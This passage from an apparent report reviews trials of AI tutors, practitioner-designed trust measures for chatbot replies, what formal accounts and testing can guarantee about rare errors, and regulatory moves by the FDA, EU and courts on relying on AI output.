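Li and colleagues conclude that the key difference from earlier, negative studies was that instructors designed the tools. That is plausible, but their trial didn't test it, because no class received a standard chatbot for comparison. The tools served an average of three teaching functions per class, and the trial was too small to show which functions helped. After exclusions, the exam results come from only 44 class-terms (a class-term is one class in one term), which explains the wide interval. One instructor reported changing the tool's instructions several times, but it still answered the discussion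 questions.

A smaller experiment suggests that AI can help students learn even without an instructor's design. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay. Some could use ordinary ChatGPT and the others could use no AI. On a test immediately afterwards, without AI, the ChatGPT group scored 0.28 standard deviations higher. A week later they were still 0.21 ahead, although this could be chance (*p* = 0.068). Cheating may explain some of the first gain, which falls to 0.15 when students who admitted breaking the rules are excluded, but nobody broke the rules on the later test.

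The students used ChatGPT in different ways. The table compares each kind of user with the control group, in standard deviations.

| Use of ChatGPT | Share of users | Essay written with AI | Essay a week later, without AI | Test a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining the topic | 61% | +0.09 | +0.23 | +0.24 |
| Both | 27% | +0.89 | +0.25 | +0.28 |
| Writing the essay | 9% | +1.50 | −0.14 | −0.24 |

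The students who had ChatGPT do the writing handed in by far the best essays but showed no benefit on the test a week later. This fits the Turkish result, but there were only about seven of these students, and students who delegate their work may differ from the others in motivation. The essay scores also rely on AI grading, which the researchers chose partly because human graders might not know the technical topics. The test scores don't have this problem, because the questions were multiple-choice.

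Experiments that assign students to different ways of using the same tool are better evidence. Contractor and Reyes found six. Steering students away from having the AI do the work raised later test scores in four, including the Turkish study, and made no clear difference in the other two.

Students can't easily tell whether they have learned. Those with ChatGPT scored higher than the control group but didn't rate their own knowledge any higher. The control group guessed that AI would have raised their score a week later by 25.5 percentage points, but the measured effect was 3.9 points.

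Contractor and Reyes fixed the study time, but students usually choose how long they spend on homework. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) used records from a commercial learning platform and found that students spent less time on mathematics problems after ChatGPT appeared and learned less from them. The study is observational, but it covers millions of interactions over nearly three years. A chatbot that makes each minute of study more productive could still reduce learning if students stop sooner.

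Other recent trials are mostly positive. Google & Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), a trial of Google's own product, reports a gain of 0.258 standard deviations among 1,763 students in Sierra Leone. *StudentBench* (2026) found that AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains on the GRE, a graduate admissions exam. However, it counted differences of up to 0.25 standard deviations as equivalent, which is about the size of the whole benefit in the other trials. Overall, the evidence favours AI tutoring that makes students do the work, while the effect of an unrestricted chatbot seems to depend on the student.

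### Trust measures designed with practitioners

If truth isn't enough, a developer needs other criteria for a tutor's replies. In August 2026, Coscia and colleagues published a set they had developed over a month of sessions with three learning engineers, who build educational software. They designed it for a digital textbook in which students summarise each page and a chatbot helps those whose summaries are poor. They began with 27 candidate measures, 18 of them from an existing survey of trustworthy AI, and ended with 20 measures in five groups, which the researchers call metrics.

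| Metric | Measures | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 2 | The reply contradicts the textbook passage |
| Diplomacy | 3 | The reply agrees with a student's mistaken claim |
| Disposition | 5 | The feedback is too vague to act on |
| Learning methods | 5 | The reply supplies an answer the student could have worked out |
| Response quality | 5 | The reply is too hard to read |

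Under the truthfulness criterion, a reply counts as a hallucination if it makes a claim that the passage neither supports nor contradicts, so even a true statement about a topic from a later chapter is a violation. The engineers cared about whether a claim served the learning objective. They also wanted replies to address what the student had said and to be encouraging, because a dismissive comment can make a student give up. They dropped privacy and robustness, which they thought depended more on the choice of model than on its instructions, and gave safety less weight because their students were adults.

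In the final test, 12 learning engineers, including those who had helped with the design, compared 30 pairs of replies. The most important rule in their written criteria was that a reply must not contain text the student could paste into a summary. Each engineer saw the 20 measures for half of the pairs. Agreement among the engineers was 0.40 without the measures and 0.49 with them, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Both are below 0.67, the usual minimum for reliable ratings, so even experts who share a product and a list of priorities can disagree considerably about good teaching.

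The rise in agreement is weak evidence that the engineers chose better replies, because they may have just followed the same warnings. The instructions that won most comparisons overall also produced the most violations, and one engineer mostly ignored the measures because they weren't connected to the written criteria. A language model judged the learning-methods measures, and no one tested whether replies with fewer violations helped students learn more. The measures are useful as a checklist, and several engineers used them that way, but the measures don't yet predict learning.

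### Learning as a label

Unlike a hospital, a school cannot use outcomes to label whether each reply helped, because nobody can observe how much a reply taught a student. That amount is the difference between her exam score with the reply and the score she would have had without it, and she takes the exam only once.

Randomised trials avoid this problem by comparing groups, which measures a tool's average effect over a term or a few sessions. This doesn't provide a label for any one of the hundreds of replies a student receives. An average gain of 0.32 standard deviations could also come from a tool that helps most students and harms some.

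The effect of a reply also depends on the student. A full solution may teach a lot to someone who has struggled with the equation for half an hour, and nothing to someone who hasn't started. The question and answer are the same in both cases, so a theory based only on whether the answer is true can't distinguish between them.

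## What a theory must show before high-stakes use

Before anyone relies on a formal theory where errors do serious harm, they need to know what it guarantees and which of its assumptions is most likely to fail. For example, a proof that *x* = 5 can be valid without helping a tutor decide whether to show the student the answer.

| Account | What it guarantees | One output or an average | Ground truth needed | Assumption likeliest to fail |
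|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singleton-rate theorem | A minimum error rate for a base model | Average | Training text without errors | The model still imitates its training text |
| Diagonal theorems | Some errors on a truth built to defeat the models | Neither | The constructed truth | Real questions resemble the constructed ones |
| Conformal prediction | A maximum share of answers with a false claim | Average, overall or within listed groups | Labelled examples | New questions resemble the labelled ones |
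| Multicalibration | Reported probabilities that roughly match accuracy | Average within listed groups | Labelled examples | Every group that matters is listed and has enough examples |
| Semantic entropy and other confidence scores | Nothing, but they rank answers by risk | One question or answer | Only to train a score or set a cutoff | Wrong answers look less certain than right ones |
| Trust index | Ratings within limits that people set | Average of several ratings | None for most qualities | High ratings mean good advice |
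| Reliance certificate | Nothing about correctness, but it records how stable a recommendation is | One recommendation | None | Stable recommendations are right |
| Proof checking | The answer meets a formal specification | One output | A specification and true facts | The specification means the same as the original text |

No measure that works without ground truth can guarantee that an answer is right, however well designed it is. If a court overruled a precedent last week, a model that still cites it gives the same output as before, so any score calculated only from the output stays the same too. Information about what is true has to come from somewhere else, such as labelled answers, a database or a specification.

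### Seven requirements

The failures in medicine, law and education suggest what an account would have to show before a hospital, law firm or exam board relied on it:

1. Experts apply its definition of error consistently. In the test of commercial legal research tools, a second marker disagreed with about one label in seven. Labels like those can't support a claim that only 1% of answers are wrong.
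2. Users can check its assumptions while the system is in use.
3. It holds for each group that the system affects, such as pregnant patients or students writing in a second language.
4. Its error limit follows from the cost of harm. The hospital should settle that cost before it sees any test results, because otherwise it can pick a figure that the product meets.
5. The system still answers often enough to be useful. In its strictest mode, Amazon's policy checker approved only 15% of the true statements.
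6. It stays valid when the model, the users or the sources change, or someone finds out quickly that it no longer holds.
7. People make better decisions with the system than without it.

Marchal and colleagues propose a shorter list of requirements for AI agents that people rely on for knowledge: demonstrable competence, falsifiability and "epistemically virtuous" behaviour. Falsifiability is close to the second requirement above, since a guarantee is of little use if nobody can discover that it has failed.

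No account in the table meets all seven requirements. Looking up a citation comes closest, because lawyers agree on what an invented case is and the check doesn't depend on which model wrote the brief. But it shows only whether the case exists. In the chest pain example, a statistical method that uses patients' outcomes as labels could meet the first four requirements for common complaints, though meeting the sixth would take continuing work.

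Suppose the chatbot's usual error rate is 5%. Each month the hospital marks 100 randomly chosen answers and investigates if it finds nine or more errors, which will lead to a needless investigation in about 6% of months. If the error rate doubles to 10%, the hospital has a 32% chance of missing the change in the first month and a 10% chance of missing it two months running. At 10,000 answers a month, each month of delay means about 500 extra wrong answers.

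One could object that doctors don't meet this list either, since nobody has shown that a particular doctor's advice is safe for every group of patients. The seventh requirement partly answers this, because it compares the system with what people would otherwise do and so doesn't require it to be perfect. But a popular chatbot can do harm on a larger scale than one doctor, because a mistaken claim about asthma affects everyone who asks about it, not just one doctor's patients.

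### Whether testing is enough

Some people think a system that passes enough tests doesn't need a theory. They point to aspirin, which went on sale in 1899, though John Vane didn't work out how it reduces pain and inflammation until 1971. If trials can justify taking a drug whose mechanism is unknown, trials could also justify relying on a language model that nobody fully understands.

This argument is strong because the best evidence about AI tutors comes from randomised trials, and no theorem predicted their results. A trial can also measure whether people make better decisions, which no formal account in the table does.

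But drugs are an imperfect comparison, because a vendor can change a chatbot overnight, while a tablet sold next year will contain the same molecule as the tablets in the trial. Drug trials also depend on a theory, though it is about sampling rather than how the drug works. Random assignment justifies comparing the two groups, and the result applies to future patients only if they resemble those in the trial. Tests of language models rely on the same assumption, which is harder to defend because a small change in the format of a question can change the advice.

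The opposing view is that testing can't reach rare errors. If a system errs with probability *p*, the chance that it makes no errors in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

With no errors in 300 trials, the limit is 0.99%. The true error rate could still be higher, but a system with such a rate would pass this test less than 5% of the time. The table gives the approximate number of trials needed for stricter limits.

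| Error rate to rule out | Trials if there are no errors | Trials if there is one error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 4.7 million |

The system also has to be far better than the limit to pass reliably. If the limit is one error in 10,000 answers, a system that errs once in 20,000 has only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 trials without an error. To have a 95% chance, it would have to err only about once in 580,000 answers.

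These figures assume that the trials are independent and the marking is perfect. Suppose the 300 trials are 30 medical cases, each in ten wordings, and the system always gets all ten wordings of a case right or all ten wrong. The test then contains only 30 independent trials, and the limit rises from 1% to 9.5%. If all 300 trials are independent but the markers miss half the errors, finding no errors gives a limit of 2%.

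At five minutes per answer, marking 30,000 answers takes 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work for one doctor. Showing the same limit separately for each of 20 groups would take 600,000 answers. If the vendor then replaces the model, the hospital has to start again, unless it has reason to think the new model errs no more often.

A theory can reduce the number of trials needed, but only by adding assumptions. Suppose a chatbot gives wrong advice 1% of the time, and a nurse who reads every reply misses 1% of errors in a training exercise. If she misses the chatbot's errors at the same rate, wrong advice reaches a patient once in 10,000 replies, and the hospital would need only a few hundred trials of the chatbot and a few hundred of the nurse. But the chatbot's errors may be harder to spot than those in the exercise. If she misses half of them, wrong advice reaches a patient once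 in 200 replies.

Instead of relying on an assumption about the nurse, the hospital could measure how well she catches the chatbot's own errors. To show that she misses fewer than 1% of them, it would need about 300 such errors, and it would have to grade about 30,000 replies to find them.

Proof checking can rule out some rare errors without trials, including errors on questions nobody thought to test. But when a model has to translate a rule or a customer's message into logic, only testing can show how often the translation is wrong.

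Testing is therefore enough for some high-stakes uses but not for others. It can show that the patient's limit of 4.8% is met for common complaints, since that takes 62 outcomes without an emergency in each group. A hospital might want a limit of 1 in 10,000 for a fatal drug dose, which testing can't establish before launch unless a program can check the dose. Testing for that limit becomes feasible after launch, because a health service that answers 10 million messages a year could follow up 30,000 of them, or 0.3%. But by then patients have acted on the answers, and at an error rate of 1 in 10,000, about 1,000 of them a year would have received wrong advice.

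### What engineers ask for

Engineers and scientists have a standard procedure for deciding when to trust computer simulations, called verification, validation and uncertainty quantification. *How Science Works* (Highfield, 2026) explains the three parts. Verification checks that the software solves its equations correctly. Validation checks how well the model represents the real system for its intended purpose. Uncertainty quantification estimates how much the result could vary because the inputs are not known exactly.

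Peter Coveney of University College London and his colleagues applied this procedure to CovidSim, the Imperial College London simulation that the UK government partly relied on in early 2020. They counted 940 parameters, picked the 60 that looked most interesting, and found that 19 of those dominated the predictions. They then ran the simulation thousands of times, drawing the uncertain parameters from ranges of plausible values. Three parameters, including the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious, accounted for between half and two thirds of the variation in predicted deaths. In one scenario, the average number of predicted deaths across the runs was almost double the figure from the single run in Imperial's report.

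This procedure is harder to apply to language models. Verification is easier than validation, since engineers can test whether the software does its arithmetic correctly. Validation requires an intended purpose, but people use a general chatbot for almost anything, so a hospital would have to validate the chatbot separately for each task.

Uncertainty quantification is even harder. Epidemiologists can give a plausible range for an infection's latent period because it has a clear meaning, but a language model has billions of parameters, and no single one has such a meaning. Coveney told Highfield that standard methods can handle about ten uncertain parameters. In October 2026, Coveney and Wouter Edeling released a method for estimating how uncertainty in a trained network's parameters affects some of its predictions. Highfield, Coveney's co-author, writes that nobody has yet shown that it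 detects a chatbot's hallucinations. Even a perfect version might miss an error that a model has learned thoroughly, such as treating an overruled precedent as current law.

### Credibility for a stated use

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has adapted part of this engineering approach to AI. The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) covers AI models that produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It defines credibility as trust, based on collected evidence, in a model's performance for a particular "context of use". A model can therefore be credible for one use and not for another, much as trusting an AI system always means trusting it to fulfil a particular contract.

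A company would follow seven steps:

1. Define the question.
2. Define the model's role in answering it.
3. Assess the risk.
4. Plan how to establish credibility.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for that use.

The amount of evidence needed depends on the risk. The FDA took the ideas behind the first three steps from an American Society of Mechanical Engineers standard for physics-based models of medical devices.

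This framework fits several of the seven requirements, especially those for a stated use and for evidence in proportion to the harm. But it doesn't cover chatbots that advise patients, and it isn't binding. It was still a draft in October 2026, according to *FDA AI Credibility Framework* (2026), a page by the software vendor IntuitionLabs.

The FDA is at an earlier stage with medical devices that use generative AI. In August 2026, it published a discussion paper and invited comments until 19 October. *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no change in policy. In its announcement, the FDA (2026) describes a "competency assessment" inspired by how physicians are trained and evaluated. A device would take benchmark tests, then go through "clinical confirmation" before reaching patients.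 Monitoring would continue after launch.

We can learn something about a medical graduate from an exam partly because we know that a person who can diagnose a difficult case on paper can nearly always recognise it when a patient describes it in different words. The triage experiments show that this doesn't hold for language models, several of which missed an asthma emergency in one format and caught it every time in another. A competency assessment for a chatbot would need direct evidence that the chatbot's performance carries over to the way patients write.

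The second stage could supply that evidence, depending on what the FDA accepts. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the options range up to prospective clinical studies, but the FDA doesn't think every device will need one. Skipping such a study is reasonable for software that drafts notes for a doctor to check, but it would be a mistake for a chatbot that advises patients directly. In the Oxford experiment, the models diagnosed well when given full cases, but the participants who used them did not.

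The FDA seems aware of this problem. According to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), an FDA paper proposes basing the level of oversight on a device's autonomy and the harm its errors could do. It suggests that products for patients may need stricter controls, because patients are less able than clinicians to recognise an error.

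Arnold & Porter reports that the FDA is also considering whether companies could provide some of the evidence after launch. Regulators already look for rare side effects of drugs this way, and it may be the only way to measure very rare errors. It works only if the company tracks what happens to patients and notices when the model changes. Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* notes that monitoring may have to include the foundation model, the general-purpose model on which a manufacturer builds its product. A manufacturer that uses another company's model may not control when it changes.

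It is unclear when any of this will become policy. The FDA's commissioner, chief AI officer and acting chief information officer had all left by July 2026. In *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, Bilodeau (2026) reports that the acting commissioner still calls AI a top priority, but that the departures have made the pace of the agency's AI plans uncertain.

### Accuracy duties in the EU

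The EU's AI Act requires systems it classes as high-risk to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and to perform consistently throughout their life. Providers must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is, how they measured its accuracy and, where appropriate, how it performs for specific groups of people. The high-risk list includes software for triaging emergency patients, evaluating what students have learned, and helping judges research and interpret the law, but not a lawyer's own research tool.

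The Act gives no number for "appropriate", which makes sense because the right level depends on the harm. A hospital given a declared average would still have to work out whether the figure applies to its own patients.

The EU postponed these duties in a law that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses on the list, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices.

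### Machine output as evidence in court

Rule 702 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence requires expert witnesses to use reliable methods, so an expert who relies on AI has to show that the AI is reliable too. But the law professor Jeffrey Bellin points out, in an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem*, 2026), that no rule clearly stops an ordinary witness, such as a police officer, from telling the jury that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit.

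A proposed Rule 707 would close this gap. In May 2026, after public comments, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) produced a new draft. The draft sets no maximum error rate, but anyone who offers AI output without an expert would have to establish that the output is based on sufficient facts and comes from reliable methods, and that the system applied those methods reliably to the case.

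The commenters' disagreement about testing was similar to the one about rare errors. Some wanted to require an expert every time, while others thought unbiased validation tests could show that a system is reliable. The committee's draft ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but allows other proof in "exceptional circumstances".

This puts explanation ahead of testing, but the reverse order seems better for language models. An expert can explain how a model samples tokens, but that doesn't show whether a particular conclusion is reliable. Tests can be better evidence for a narrow task. Researchers could test a program that compares faces, for instance, on thousands of pairs with known answers. Neither kind of proof is likely to be available for ChatGPT's opinion about who committed a crime, because there is no agreed set of similar cases with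 known answers to test it on.

Bellin proposes a solution based on the hearsay rule, which generally excludes statements made outside court. The committee considers that rule a poor fit because its remedy is to cross-examine whoever made the statement, and nobody can cross-examine an AI system.

No version of Rule 707 will take effect soon. The committee decided in May 2026 not to recommend it, and *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) estimated then that any version was more than three years from taking effect. At a meeting on 15 October, expert panellists struggled to distinguish "AI-generated" conclusions from the ordinary use of software, according to *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (Baker Botts, 2026). On 3 November, *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (Overley, 2026) reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project.

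Ontario may act sooner. Its Civil Rules Committee has proposed that parties disclose the AI system, its training methods and the prompts behind any AI-generated evidence, while judges would keep the discretion to assess its reliability. Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026), by a member of the subcommittee that drafted the proposals, described the final text as imminent in mid-November. Disclosing the prompts would help when a lawyer tries ten wordings and shows the judge only the answer he likes, provided he has to disclose all ten.

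A California law signed on 30 September 2026 requires lawyers to personally verify every citation in their own filings from 1 January 2027 (Medeiros and Ross, *AI in Litigation*). They must also take reasonable steps to verify other AI-generated content. For these filings, the state therefore avoids having to decide how reliable a tool must be.
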